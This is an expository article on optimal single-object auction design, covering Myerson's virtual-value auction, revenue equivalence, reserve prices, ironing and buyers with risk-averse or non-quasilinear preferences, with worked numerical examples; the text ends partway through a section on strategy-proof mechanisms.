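# Optimal auctions for one object: from one buyer to many, with quasilinear and risk-averse preferences

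## The selling problem and the two kinds of preference

An optimal auction is a selling procedure that maximizes the seller's expected revenue when the seller does not know how much the buyers are willing to pay. Here, "auction" covers fixed prices, entry fees, lotteries for the object, and any mixture of these, as well as open sales with rising bids and sealed tenders. The theory took its present form when Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, solved the problem for one object and any number of buyers. Everybody in that model is risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average gains and losses. Maskin and Riley (1984), in *Optimal Auctions with Risk Averse Buyers*, studied buyers who dislike risk, which makes the problem much harder.

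### Seller, buyers and prior

A seller has one indivisible object and faces n possible buyers. The object is worth nothing to the seller if it stays unsold. Each buyer has a *type*, written θ, which is private information that determines the buyer's preferences. It is usually the most the buyer would pay for the object. The seller cannot observe types but has a *prior*, a probability distribution over them with density f and distribution function F, where F(θ) is the probability that a buyer's type is θ or lower. Buyers hold the same beliefs about one another as the seller does. A convenient prior for examples is the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, for which F(θ) = θ.

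Myerson used a painting to illustrate two reasons a seller may not know how much a buyer is willing to pay. The seller may not know how much the buyer enjoys looking at it, or the buyer may have private evidence about whether it is an old master or a copy. In the second case, learning a rival's opinion would change the buyer's own valuation. The basic model includes only the uncertainty about taste, so nobody changes their valuation after learning what someone else thinks.

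Types are also independent, so a buyer's own type carries no information about anyone else's. This assumption matters for how much the seller can earn. Maskin and Riley point out that if all buyers instead had the same value, unknown to the seller, the seller could capture their entire gain by charging the highest bidder the second-highest bid, since the two bids would be equal. Independence is also technically useful because it makes a buyer's chance of winning depend on the buyer's report but not on the buyer's true type.

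The seller is risk-neutral throughout. According to Maskin and Riley, this matters little for the qualitative results with a single buyer, but their method for two or more buyers depends on it, because only a risk-neutral seller's payoff depends on each buyer's average chance of winning and on no finer detail. The assumption leaves out how the seller's risk aversion affects the *reserve price*, the lowest price at which the seller will sell. A reserve is a gamble between a better price and no sale, and *Identification and Estimation of Seller Risk Aversion in Ascending Auctions* (2025) proves that the best reserve falls as the seller becomes more risk-averse. For example, if there is one buyer whose value is uniform between 0 and 1, the buyer accepts a price p with probability 1 − p. A risk-neutral seller maximises p(1 − p) and charges 1/2, while a seller whose utility is the square root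 of revenue maximises (1 − p)√p and charges 1/3.

### Why it is enough to ask

The set of possible selling procedures is too large to search directly, but the *revelation principle* lets the seller consider only direct mechanisms in which buyers report honestly. In a *direct mechanism*, each buyer reports a type, and an announced rule turns the reports into a winning probability q and a payment t for every buyer. An equilibrium of a procedure is a way of bidding for each buyer that is best given how the others bid. For any procedure and any equilibrium of it, the seller can build a direct mechanism that works out from each report the bid a buyer of that type would have made, then applies the original rules to those bids. If a buyer could gain by misreporting, that buyer could also have gained in the original procedure by bidding like another type, which the equilibrium rules out. So honest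 reporting is an equilibrium of the direct mechanism, and every buyer gets the same outcome as before.

A simple example is the sealed-bid first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays their bid. With two risk-neutral buyers and the uniform prior, each buyer bids half of their value in equilibrium. In the direct version, the buyers report their values, and the one with the higher report wins and pays half of that report.

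According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), Allan Gibbard formulated the first version of the revelation principle in 1973, several economists independently extended it over the following years, and Myerson gave it its most general form. The survey adds that the principle is limited to one chosen equilibrium, and that a mechanism with a good equilibrium may also have bad ones.

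### Honest reports and voluntary participation

Buyers must have an incentive to report truthfully, and this requirement has a strong and a weak form. The strong form is *strategy-proofness*, which means that truthful reporting is best for each buyer whatever the others report. The standard example is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Brown University's *Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2025) uses its other name, the Vickrey auction, after the economist William Vickrey.

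Suppose there are two buyers, and the first values the object at 70. If the rival bids 50, an honest bid of 70 wins at a price of 50 and leaves a gain of 20. Any other bid above 50 has the same effect, and a bid below 50 forgoes the gain. If the rival bids 90, a bid of 70 loses and the buyer pays nothing. To win, the buyer would have to bid above 90 and pay 90 for something worth 70. The buyer's own bid affects whether they win but not the price, so they gain nothing by shading it. The argument doesn't depend on the prior. It doesn't depend on the buyer's attitude to risk either, because for any given rival bid the buyer is choosing between two certain outcomes.

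A mechanism is *Bayesian incentive compatible* if truthful reporting is best on average over the others' types, provided that the others report truthfully. The first-price auction in its direct form meets this condition, but not the stronger one that truthful reporting be best whatever the others report. With the uniform prior, a buyer of type θ who reports r wins with probability r and then pays r/2, for an expected gain of r(θ − r/2), which is largest at r = θ. But a buyer with value 0.8 who knew that the rival had reported 0.2 would do better to report 0.3, which would still win, and pay 0.15 instead of 0.4. Bayesian incentive compatibility is therefore a weaker requirement, but it depends on the prior being right.

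The other constraint is participation. A mechanism is *individually rational* if no buyer does worse by taking part than by staying out, which means winning nothing and paying nothing. The second-price auction satisfies this for every combination of types, since a winner who bids truthfully never pays more than the object is worth to them. In a Bayesian model, the usual requirement is only that each type's expected utility from taking part is at least its utility from staying out.

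We can draw the choices an auction gives a buyer. Call a payment together with a winning probability a *bundle*, (t, q), and call the set of bundles that a buyer can reach by varying the report a *menu*. In the second-price auction, once the rival has bid 50, the menu has only two bundles worth considering, (0, 0) and (50, 1), so the buyer faces a fixed price of 50. Before the rival's bid is known, the menu consists of average payments and winning probabilities. With two buyers and the uniform prior, a report of r yields a winning probability of r and an average payment of r²/2, so the menu is the curve t = q²/2. The first-price auction, where the buyer pays r/2 with probability r, generates the same curve, so a risk-neutral buyer is indifferent between the two auctions.

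### When the payment falls due

*Quasilinear* preferences are those whose utility is linear in money. The standard example is θq − t, where θ is the object's value to the buyer, q is the chance of getting it, and t is the payment. Here the buyer pays t whether or not they win. In real auctions usually only the winner pays, and the utility is then q(θ − t). The two forms are equivalent for a risk-neutral buyer, because q(θ − t) = θq − qt, which is θq − T if T is the average payment qt. The only difference for the seller is that a bundle (t, q) now earns qt on average instead of t.

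*Risk-averse* buyers prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same average, so it matters to them when and under what circumstances they pay. Suppose a buyer has 16 in the bank, values the object at 63, and has an even chance of winning it. One seller charges 15 whether or not the buyer wins, and another charges 30 only if the buyer wins. The average payment is 15 in both cases. Counting the object as 63, the buyer ends up with either 64 or 1 under the first arrangement, and either 49 or 16 under the second. Both average 32.5.

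Now let the buyer's utility be the square root of final wealth. Paying whether or not the buyer wins gives an expected utility of (8 + 1)/2 = 4.5, paying only on winning gives (7 + 4)/2 = 5.5, and staying out gives 4. The risk-averse buyer prefers to pay only on winning, so the seller can raise that price. At a price of 54 on winning, the buyer's final wealth is 25 or 16, and expected utility is (5 + 4)/2 = 4.5, the same as under the flat charge of 15. The seller's expected revenue rises from 15 to 27.

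The seller may do better by leaving buyers some risk. The calculation holds the buyer's utility and winning probability fixed, but Maskin and Riley stress that insurance usually changes how buyers bid. If low bids carry little risk, an eager buyer may be tempted to pose as a reluctant one. Imposing some risk on low bidders discourages this, which can gain the seller more than the risk loses her. Maskin and Riley's model therefore has separate payments for winners and losers, which includes both conventions as special cases.

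The risk-averse utility used most often below is q√(θ − t). It is the same square root, with starting wealth set to zero and payment due only on winning, so losing gives zero. A buyer with this utility may misreport in an auction designed for risk-neutral buyers. In the direct first-price auction above, where the winner pays half the report, this buyer maximises r√(θ − r/2), and the best report is 4θ/3 as long as that does not exceed 1. A buyer with value 0.6 reports 0.8, giving up some profit for a better chance of winning. In the second-price auction, truthful reporting remains optimal for this buyer.

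A fourth utility, θq − t², captures an income effect. The buyer always pays t, but each further unit of payment hurts more than the last. If θ is 18, an extra half chance of winning is worth 9 units of utility. A buyer paying nothing so far would pay 3 for it, since 3² − 0² = 9. A buyer already paying 4 would add only 1, since 5² − 4² = 9. With θq − t, both would add 9. The utility θq − t² is therefore not quasilinear, and it is not a case of risk aversion in the ordinary sense either. Goswami (2024), in *Optimal Strategy-proof Mechanisms on Single-crossing Domains*, observes that it can be written as an expected utility, but not over the buyer's final wealth.

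### Putting types in order

Each bundle is a point in a plane, with the payment t on the horizontal axis and the winning probability q on the vertical axis. An *indifference curve* joins bundles that a given buyer likes equally well. It slopes upward because a buyer who pays more needs a better chance of winning to be equally well off. Its slope is the extra probability needed per extra unit of payment. Differentiating the four utilities gives the slopes.

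| Utility | When the buyer pays t | Slope of the indifference curve |
|---|---|---|
| θq − t | always | 1/θ |
| q(θ − t) | only on winning | q/(θ − t) |
| θq − t² | always | 2t/θ |
| q√(θ − t) | only on winning | q/(2(θ − t)) |

In every row the slope falls as θ rises, at least where t and q are positive and, for the buyers who pay only on winning, t is below θ. Higher types therefore need less extra probability to accept a higher payment. Two curves belonging to different types can meet at most once, since the flatter one stays flatter. This is the *single-crossing* property. *Strategy-proof Selling* (Goswami, 2024) defines it by how often the curves meet, without reference to a utility formula. Under the two utilities with payment only on winning, the buyer is indifferent to t when q is zero, because he never pays, and indifferent to q when t equals θ. Goswami treats such preferences separately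 for this reason.

Preferences that are linear in money need not satisfy single-crossing. Goswami gives the family q^δ − t, where the type is the exponent δ. Types δ = 1/3 and δ = 2/3 would both pay 1/3 to raise their winning probability from 1/27 to 8/27, so two of their indifference curves meet twice. For the step from 0 to 1/27, the type with δ = 1/3 would pay more, 1/3 against 1/9. For the step from 8/27 to 1, the type with δ = 2/3 would pay more, 5/9 against 1/3, so neither can be called the "higher" type.

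Where types do have an order, the seller has far fewer lies to check. Suppose the types are 1, 4 and 10, with utility θq − t. The seller plans to give the lowest type nothing, the middle type an even chance of the object for a payment of 2, and the highest type the object for certain for a payment of 7. Type 4 finds the even chance at least as good as nothing. Type 10 needs less extra probability to justify any payment, so it must strictly prefer the even chance to nothing. Type 10 also likes its own bundle at least as well as the even chance (both give a gain of 3), so it will not pose as type 1, and the seller does not need to check that lie separately. The same reasoning shows that type 1 will not pose as type 10, and it extends to any number of types.

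The saving grows quickly with the number of types. With ten types, there are 90 possible misreports but only 18 between neighbours. Rochet and Stole (2003), in *The Economics of Multidimensional Screening*, reduce the number to nine in the standard pricing model with utility linear in money, because only the temptation to imitate the next type down matters at the seller's optimum, provided that higher types receive more.

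An order on types is sufficient for this shortcut but not always necessary. Carroll (2012), in *When Are Local Incentive Constraints Sufficient*, proved that checking nearby misreports is enough whenever the possible utility functions form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two types' utility functions is also the utility function of some type. Carroll's 2011 draft adds that the check must cover misreports in both directions between neighbouring types, and that the argument for Bayesian incentive compatibility relies on independent types. Kartik and Kleiner (2025), in *Convex Choice*, linked the sufficiency of local checks to the condition that, for any menu, the types that make the same choice form a convex set, which is an interval when types lie on a line.

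### Three questions for every selling problem

A seller with one buyer can promise the object to every type above 1/2, but a seller with two buyers cannot promise this to both, because under the uniform prior both types exceed 1/2 a quarter of the time. With n buyers, the winning probabilities must add up to at most one for every combination of reports, so the menu the seller offers one buyer limits what she can offer the others.

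Linearity in money is the most convenient condition on preferences for solving the selling problem, but also the least realistic. Single-crossing is a separate condition, and neither implies the other. The family θq − t² satisfies single-crossing but is not linear in money, while q^δ − t is linear in money but does not satisfy single-crossing. Some results also require a set of types rich enough that, for any trade of payment against probability, some type is indifferent.

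How much an auction relies on the prior also matters. The second-price auction without a reserve doesn't use the prior at all, while Myerson's optimal auction uses F and f at every type, through a "virtual value" that measures what serving a type is worth to the seller after allowing for the gains that higher types keep. A wrong prior can lose the seller revenue even with a single buyer. A seller who believes the buyer's value is uniform between 0 and 1 will charge 1/2. If the value is actually uniform between 0 and 2, that price earns 3/8 on average, whereas the optimal price of 1 would earn 1/2.

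## Risk-neutral buyers: Myerson's auction

When buyers are risk-neutral, with utility θq − t, a fixed price is optimal for a seller facing one buyer. If there are several buyers whose values are drawn independently from the same regular prior, a second-price auction with that price as the reserve is optimal. Myerson derived both results from one formula, which removes payments from the problem so that the seller only has to rank types.

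### One buyer and a fixed price

With one buyer, a direct mechanism consists of a winning probability q(θ) and a payment t(θ) for each report. An honest buyer of type θ gets U(θ) = θq(θ) − t(θ). If the same buyer poses as type s, the result is θq(s) − t(s), which equals U(s) + (θ − s)q(s), since type θ values the same chance of winning more than type s does. Honest reporting therefore requires

U(θ) ≥ U(s) + (θ − s)q(s) for all θ and s.

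Swapping the roles of θ and s gives a second inequality. Together, for s below θ, they give

(θ − s)q(s) ≤ U(θ) − U(s) ≤ (θ − s)q(θ).

So q(s) ≤ q(θ), meaning that a higher type never has a smaller chance of winning. Dividing by θ − s and letting s approach θ also shows that U rises at the rate q(θ). Taking the lowest type to be 0, this gives the *envelope formula*:

U(θ) = U(0) + ∫₀^θ q(s) ds.

Conversely, if q never falls and U satisfies this formula, no type gains by lying. So the seller's choices of q and U(0) determine the payments, which are t(θ) = θq(θ) − ∫₀^θ q(s) ds − U(0).

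This is enough to show that a fixed price is optimal. Hartline (2013), in *Optimal Mechanisms*, points out that any rising q can be read as a random price. The seller draws a price so that it is at or below θ with probability q(θ), and the buyer accepts or refuses. The winning probabilities are the same as in the original mechanism, so if type 0's payoff is zero in both, the envelope formula implies that the average payments are the same too. The revenue of any mechanism is therefore an average of the revenues from fixed prices, and the best fixed price earns at least that average.

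For example, the menu t = q²/2 from the previous section gives type θ a winning probability of θ, just as a price drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 would. Under the uniform prior, this random price earns the average of p(1 − p), which is 1/6, while the best fixed price of 1/2 earns 1/4. The argument holds for any prior, so a seller with a single risk-neutral buyer never needs a lottery.

### The virtual value

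With several buyers the seller can't just pick the best price for each, so it helps to know what each type contributes to revenue. Expected revenue is the average of t(θ) over the prior. Substituting the payment formula gives the average of θq(θ), minus the average of ∫₀^θ q(s) ds, minus U(0). In the second term, q(s) counts once for every type above s, and those types have total probability 1 − F(s). The term therefore equals ∫ q(s)(1 − F(s)) ds, and collecting everything under one integral gives

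expected revenue = ∫ q(θ) [θ − (1 − F(θ))/f(θ)] f(θ) dθ − U(0).

The expression in square brackets is the *virtual value* of type θ, written ψ(θ). It measures what the seller gains by serving that type. Raising the chance of winning for types near θ brings in θ from each of them per unit of probability, and these types have density f(θ). But every higher type could pose as one of them, so the seller has to leave a little more surplus to all the higher types, who make up a share 1 − F(θ) of the population. Dividing that cost by f(θ) gives the cost per buyer with a type near θ.

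The seller now sets U(0) = 0 and serves exactly the types with a positive virtual value. For the uniform prior, ψ(θ) = θ − (1 − θ) = 2θ − 1, which is positive above 1/2, so the price is again 1/2. A buyer of type 0.3 would pay 0.3 for an object worth nothing to the seller, but serving that type would lower payments from higher types by 0.7, so its virtual value is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4.

### Many buyers: one choice per profile

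Give each buyer i their own prior, with virtual value ψᵢ, and let Qᵢ(θᵢ) be the buyer's *interim winning probability*, the chance of winning averaged over the types of the others. Types are independent, so a buyer's report affects the buyer's prospects only through Qᵢ and the average payment. The one-buyer derivation goes through with Qᵢ in place of q. Adding up the buyers, and writing each Qᵢ as an average over *profiles* (lists of everyone's types), gives

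expected revenue = average over profiles of [ψ₁(θ₁)q₁ + … + ψₙ(θₙ)qₙ] − U₁(0) − … − Uₙ(0),

where qᵢ is buyer i's chance of winning at that profile. If the lowest types get nothing, expected revenue is simply the expected virtual value of the winner, counting an unsold object as zero.

This expression does not contain the payments, so two auctions that always give the object to the same buyer, and leave the lowest types with the same gain, earn the seller the same revenue on average. This is the *revenue equivalence* theorem, and it applies even to unusual auctions. Riley and Samuelson (1981), in *Optimal Auctions*, describe a "sad loser" auction for two buyers, in which the higher bidder gets the object and keeps their bid, while the lower bidder forfeits theirs. Under the uniform prior and with an entry fee of 1/4, buyers with values below 1/2 stay out, and the bids of the others grow without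 limit as their values approach 1. The seller still earns 5/12 on average, the same as in a second-price auction with a reserve of 1/2.

The theorem doesn't apply when the object can go to a buyer other than the one who values it most. In Riley and Samuelson's "matching auction", the second buyer may take the object at the price the first has offered, as a tenant sometimes can when their house is for sale. With a minimum price of 1/2, a first buyer whose value exceeds 1/2 bids exactly 1/2. The second buyer then takes the object whenever it is worth at least 1/2 to them, even if the first values it more, and revenue falls to 3/8.

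To maximise revenue, the seller can treat each profile as a separate problem. She gives the object to the buyer with the highest virtual value if that value is positive, and otherwise keeps it. Andreyanov, Krasikov and Suzdaltsev (2026), in *Reduced Forms*, explain that she can solve each profile separately because revenue is linear in the winning probabilities. Without linearity, she has to choose whole functions Qᵢ at once and use *Border's condition* to check that they are feasible with a single object.

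Revenue is linear here because preferences are linear in money. For a buyer with utility θq − t², the envelope formula still holds, but it fixes t² instead of t. The payment is then the square root of θq(θ) − ∫₀^θ q(s) ds, so the contributions of different types to revenue no longer separate. Goswami therefore characterises strategy-proof mechanisms for such buyers without using virtual values or revenue equivalence.

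The profile-by-profile solution does not impose the requirement that a higher type never has a smaller chance of winning. If each ψᵢ rises with the type, the prior is called *regular*, and the solution meets the requirement anyway, since a buyer who wins with one type would also win with any higher type against the same rivals. The winner pays the lowest type with which they would still have won, and nobody else pays. The winner's report does not affect the price, so the auction is strategy-proof, even though the seller only required honesty to be optimal on average over the other buyers' types.

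If all buyers share one regular prior, the highest type also has the highest virtual value. The optimal auction is then a second-price auction with a reserve r at which ψ(r) = 0. With n buyers uniform between 0 and 1, the highest value v has density nvⁿ⁻¹, so expected revenue is the integral of (2v − 1)nvⁿ⁻¹ from 1/2 to 1:

(n − 1)/(n + 1) + 2⁻ⁿ/(n + 1).

This comes to 1/4 for one buyer, 5/12 for two and 17/32 for three. The first term is the average second-highest value, which the seller would earn with no reserve.

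The expected revenue with two buyers can also be computed directly. With probability 1/4, both values are below 1/2 and the seller keeps the object. With probability 1/2, only one value is above 1/2, and that buyer pays 1/2. With probability 1/4, both values are above 1/2, and the winner pays the lower one, which is 2/3 on average. Expected revenue is therefore (1/2)(1/2) + (1/4)(2/3) = 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12.

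### Why more buyers do not change the reserve

Riley and Samuelson proved that the seller's best reserve price is the same for any number of buyers, even though a good offer is more likely when there are more of them.

If the seller raises the reserve from r to r + δ, where δ is tiny, she gains δ when exactly one buyer's value is above the reserve, which has probability nF(r)ⁿ⁻¹(1 − F(r)). She loses a sale at r when the highest value falls between r and r + δ, which has probability of about nF(r)ⁿ⁻¹f(r)δ. Both probabilities contain the factor nF(r)ⁿ⁻¹ because the reserve only matters to a buyer whose rivals are all below it. At the optimal reserve, the expected gain equals the expected loss, and cancelling the common factors leaves 1 − F(r) = rf(r). This is the condition ψ(r) = 0, so the optimal reserve doesn't depend on n. If the object is worth v₀ to the seller, the condition becomes r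 = v₀ + (1 − F(r))/f(r), so the reserve exceeds v₀.

A rising-bid auction gives the same answer. Suppose all but one of the buyers have dropped out, the last of them at a price of c. The seller has learned only that the remaining buyer's value is above c. Cutting off the part of the prior below c divides both 1 − F and f by 1 − F(c), so the ratio (1 − F)/f and every remaining virtual value are unchanged. If c is below r, she should still ask for r. If c is above r, all the remaining types have positive virtual values, and she should sell at c. Extra buyers tend to raise c but do not change r.

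A low reserve loses the seller little revenue and gains more. With two buyers whose values are uniform on [0, 1] and a reserve of δ, both values are below δ with probability δ², and the seller then loses δ/3 on average. With probability 2δ(1 − δ), exactly one value is below δ, and the reserve raises the price by δ/2 on average. The expected net gain is δ² − 4δ³/3, which is positive for small δ and reaches its maximum of 1/12 at δ = 1/2, raising expected revenue from 1/3 to 5/12.

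The seller can also exclude low types with an entry fee, but the right fee depends on the number of buyers, n. A buyer with value r wins only when nobody else enters, and then pays nothing beyond the fee, so a fee of rF(r)ⁿ⁻¹ makes this buyer indifferent to entering. With uniformly distributed values, the fee is 1/4 for two buyers and 1/8 for three.

These results assume that the seller can commit to keeping the object if no bid meets the reserve. With n buyers whose values are uniformly distributed, the object remains unsold with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and she is then tempted to hold another auction with a lower reserve. McAfee and Vincent study this problem over an unlimited number of rounds. Riley and Samuelson argue that if buyers expect a second round, everyone whose value is above its lower reserve will plan to take part. The cut-off type is then no longer optimal, and the seller earns less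 than if she could commit.

### When buyers come from different priors

The ranking of virtual values can differ from the ranking of values when the seller has different priors about different buyers. Let Alice's value a be uniform between 0 and 1 and Bob's value b be uniform between 0 and 2. Their virtual values are 2a − 1 and 2b − 2, so Alice faces a reserve of 1/2 and Bob a reserve of 1. When both values exceed their reserves, Alice wins if a is greater than b − 1/2, so she can win even if Bob's value is higher than hers, as long as the difference is less than 1/2.

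If a = 0.8 and b = 1.2, the virtual values are 0.6 and 0.4. Alice wins although Bob values the object more, and she pays 0.7, the lowest value at which she would still have won. The probability that Alice wins despite valuing the object less than Bob is 1/8, and the probability that the seller keeps it is 1/4.

Averaging the higher virtual value, or zero when both are negative, gives an expected revenue of 31/48, or about 0.65. A second-price auction without a reserve would earn 5/12, or about 0.42. A second-price auction with the same reserve for both buyers would earn at most about 0.56, with a reserve of 3/4.

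Myerson explains that handicapping the buyer with the higher upper limit discourages that buyer from understating a high value. Without the handicap, Bob could usually win at a low price, because Alice can never push the price above 1. The handicap also means that a buyer can do worse when the seller thinks his value may be higher. If Bob's value is 0.9, he would sometimes win if the seller thought it was uniform between 0 and 1, but he never wins when she thinks it may be as high as 2. The handicap works only if buyers cannot resell, since Alice could otherwise win with the lower value and sell the object to Bob.

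### Virtual value as marginal revenue

Bulow and Roberts (1989), in *The Simple Economics of Optimal Auctions*, showed that the virtual value is a familiar quantity from the theory of monopoly. Replace one buyer of unknown type by a large market of customers whose values follow F. At a price p, a fraction x = 1 − F(p) of them buy, so F describes a demand curve. Revenue is xp, and its derivative with respect to the quantity x is

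p + x(dp/dx) = p − (1 − F(p))/f(p),

since dp/dx = −1/f(p). This derivative is the monopolist's *marginal revenue*, what she earns from one more sale after allowing for the price cut needed to make it, and it is the same as the virtual value. For the uniform prior p = 1 − x, so revenue is x − x² and marginal revenue is 1 − 2x, or 2p − 1.

A monopolist who serves several separate markets from a limited stock sells each unit in the market with the highest marginal revenue, and stops selling once marginal revenue would be negative. The optimal auction follows the same rule with buyers in place of markets. The handicap on Bob is then ordinary price discrimination, where the market with stronger demand faces the higher price. Bulow and Roberts show that the solution has the same form even though the constraints differ slightly, since the monopolist has a limit on total sales while the auctioneer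 can deliver at most one object at every profile.

In their example, one buyer's value is uniform between 0 and 10 and the other's is uniform between 10 and 30. An ordinary rising-bid auction earns 5 on average, because the second buyer always wins and pays the price at which the first drops out. A minimum bid of 15 raises the average to 11.25. Ranking the buyers by marginal revenue, with minimum bids of 5 for the first and 15 for the second, raises it to about 12.08.

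### When the virtual value falls: ironing

A prior is not regular if the virtual value falls anywhere, as it does where the density drops sharply. Bulow and Roberts give an example in which four-fifths of the probability is spread evenly between 20 and 60 and the remaining fifth between 60 and 100. The virtual value is 2θ − 70 below 60 and 2θ − 100 above it, so it rises to 50, drops to 20, and then rises to 100. Type 58 has a virtual value of 46 and type 65 only 30. A seller who always picked the buyer with the highest virtual value would prefer type 58 to type 65, so type 65 would have reason to pose as type 58.

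The solution is to treat all types in an interval as equal, which economists call *ironing*. Here the interval runs from 55 to 70. The average virtual value inside it is 40, which is also the virtual value at each end, so replacing the virtual values in the interval with 40 gives a function that never decreases.

If two such buyers both have types in the interval, the seller picks one at random, who pays 55. If one has a type above 70 and the other has a type in the interval, the higher type wins and pays 62.5. At that price a buyer of type 70 gains 7.5, the same as from an even chance of buying at 55, so no buyer with a type above 70 gains by pretending to be in the interval.

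When both buyers' values are in the interval, choosing a buyer at random gives an average virtual value of 40, while always choosing the buyer with the higher value would give 37.8. Both values fall in the interval so rarely that ironing adds only about 0.05 to a revenue of 38.

We can see why no other incentive-compatible rule does better by plotting the revenue from a price against the probability x that it sells. A price of 70 sells with probability 0.15 and earns 10.5, a price of 60 sells with probability 0.2 and earns 12, and a price of 55 sells with probability 0.3 and earns 16.5. If the seller instead charges 70 with probability 2/3 and 55 with probability 1/3, she also sells with probability 0.2 but earns 12.5. Between 0.15 and 0.3, the revenue curve dips below the straight line joining its endpoints, and the seller can earn the revenue on that line by mixing the two prices.

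Brown University's *Non-regular Distributions & Ironing* (2025) turns this into a short proof. Any rule under which higher types win more often is a mixture of prices, so its revenue is at most that given by the bridged curve. The ironed auction treats all types between 55 and 70 alike, so it never uses a price strictly inside the dent. Its revenue therefore equals that given by the bridged curve, which is the most any rule can earn.

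A seller with only one of these buyers would charge 35, where the virtual value is zero, and the dent would not matter. Ironing becomes useful when buyers compete and the seller has to decide how often each type wins.

Menicucci (2021) proved that without regularity, the best reserve in an ordinary second-price auction can rise with n. One of Hartline's examples shows how. A buyer's value is uniform between 0 and 3 with probability 3/4, and uniform between 3 and 8 with probability 1/4. The virtual value turns positive at 2, negative at 3, and positive again at 4.

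With one buyer, a price of 2 earns 1 and a price of 4 earns 0.8. A reserve of 4 gives up profitable sales when the highest value lies between 2 and 3, but avoids sales with negative virtual value when it lies between 3 and 4. As the number of buyers grows, the first case becomes less likely relative to the second. A reserve of 2 is better with up to 17 buyers, and a reserve of 4 is better with 18 or more. In the fully optimal auction, the reserve is 2 for any number of buyers, because ironing pools the values whose virtual value is negative with neighbouring values and gives the whole interval a positive virtual value of about 0.76.

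### Where the prior enters

If the buyers share a regular prior, the only number the seller needs from it is the reserve price. She needs more information if the buyers have different priors, because she has to compare their virtual values at every type profile. She also needs more if a prior is not regular, because its shape determines which types to pool.

Myerson points out that buyers will still take part and report truthfully if the seller has the densities wrong. Once she has decided who wins at each profile of types, the winner pays the lowest type that would still have won (or, with ironing, an amount calculated similarly from the winning probabilities), and this calculation doesn't use the densities. Suppose she believes that Alice's and Bob's values are both uniform between 0 and 1, but Bob's is actually uniform between 0 and 2. She sets a reserve of 1/2 for both and sells to the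 higher bidder. Both still bid honestly, but she earns 25/48 on average instead of the 31/48 she could have earned with the correct densities.

The information a buyer needs in order to bid depends on the form of the auction. With two uniform buyers and a reserve of 1/2, a first-price auction has the same expected revenue, 5/12, as a second-price auction, but under Riley and Samuelson's formula a buyer of type θ bids θ/2 + 1/(8θ). To calculate this bid, the buyer must know the prior and trust that the rival uses it too.

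It also depends on types being independent. Myerson considers two buyers who each value the object at 10 or 100. Both values are 10 with probability 1/3, both are 100 with probability 1/3, and each of the mixed cases has probability 1/6. The seller sells to a buyer with the highest reported value, at that value, but anyone who reports 10 must also accept a side bet, paying 30 if the other buyer reports 100 and receiving 15 if the other reports 10. When a buyer's value is 10, the other's is also 10 with probability 2/3, so the bet breaks even on average. A buyer with a value of 100 would lose 15 on average from the bet, exactly what that buyer would gain by reporting 10 to get the object at a lower price.

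The seller earns 70, the full expected value of the object to whichever buyer values it most. The seller calculates the stakes of the bet from the joint prior, so if she misjudges how correlated the two values are, she can no longer count on honest reports. If types were independent, such a bet would have the same expected value for both types of buyer, so it could not deter the high type from lying.

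## One buyer with any ordered preferences

The previous section derived the fixed price from a formula that recovers payments from winning probabilities, but the formula is convenient only when utility is linear in money. Goswami studies one buyer without using this formula. The seller picks a short menu of bundles and finds the types who are indifferent between neighbouring ones, which is enough to compute revenue for any preferences ordered by single-crossing. When utility is θq − t, this method gives the same fixed price. When utility is θq − t², the best menu can include lotteries, even with only one buyer.

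### Which families of preferences have an order

Goswami starts from preferences over bundles, without choosing a utility function to represent them. A preference is *continuous monotone* if the buyer strictly prefers a lower payment at every winning probability, the buyer strictly prefers a higher winning probability at every payment, and small changes in a bundle never make its ranking jump. Kazumura, Mishra and Serizawa, who work with much larger sets of these preferences, call them classical. Utilities in which the buyer pays only on winning, such as q√(θ − t), don't represent preferences of this kind.

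A single-crossing set of these preferences is *rich* if, whenever one bundle has both a higher payment and a higher winning probability than another, some preference in the set has an indifference curve through both bundles. Only one preference in the set does, because single crossing allows the indifference curves of two different preferences to meet at most once.

The preferences θq − t and θq − t² both qualify when θ can be any positive number. For the bundles (t, q) = (1, 0.2) and (3, 0.6), the indifferent type is (3 − 1)/(0.6 − 0.2) = 5 under θq − t and (9 − 1)/(0.6 − 0.2) = 20 under θq − t². The same division gives exactly one positive θ for any other pair in which one bundle has both the higher t and the higher q.

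The family q^δ − t doesn't satisfy single-crossing, and it isn't rich either. Every member is indifferent between (0, 0) and (1, 1), so none is indifferent between (0, 0) and (2, 1). The family describes buyers who give probabilities too much weight, and Goswami modifies part of it to satisfy single-crossing. For exponents δ between 1/4 and 1/3, a higher exponent means a greater willingness to pay for extra probability as long as q is above e⁻³, or about 0.05. Goswami picks a cutoff above that level and makes utility linear in q below it, with a slope that rises with δ.

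No preference can be added to a rich single-crossing set without violating single crossing. Any preference outside the set has an indifference curve through some pair of bundles, one larger than the other. Some member of the set also has an indifference curve through those two bundles, so the two curves meet twice.

At any bundle, the type with the flatter indifference curve is the higher one. The ranking of two types is the same at every bundle, so the types have a single order. Goswami proves that this order matches the real line by drawing a quarter circle around (0, 0), with a radius below 1 and without its end points. Each type's indifference curve through (0, 0) slopes upward while the arc slopes downward, so they meet once. For each point on the arc, exactly one type is indifferent between that point and (0, 0). The payment at the meeting point can therefore label the type, and higher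 types get higher labels.

With a radius of 1/2 and utility θq − t, type 3/4 has the point (0.3, 0.4) and type 4/3 has the point (0.4, 0.3). With utility θq − t², the point (0.3, 0.4) belongs to type 0.225. The labels only give the order of the types, but they are enough to define intervals of types and a prior over them.

The arc argument gives every type in a rich single-crossing set a single number, which implies that one parameter is enough to describe the set. Goswami argues that two may still be needed, using an example that combines the utilities θ√q − t², for θ up to 2, with the utilities 2√q − αt², for α up to 1. The example is meant to describe buyers who value the object most but differ in how much they mind paying. All these preferences fall into one order, and α is unnecessary. Dividing 2√q − αt² by α doesn't change the buyer's preferences and gives (2/α)√q − t², so the whole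 set is θ√q − t² with θ running over all positive numbers. The theory does not cover buyers who differ in two independent ways.

### Two conditions for honest reporting

Goswami shows that every strategy-proof mechanism has two properties.

The first is *monotonicity*. A higher type gets either the same bundle as a lower type or one with both a higher payment and a higher winning probability. If the lower type had the larger bundle and liked it at least as well as the smaller one, the higher type would strictly prefer the larger bundle and misreport to get it.

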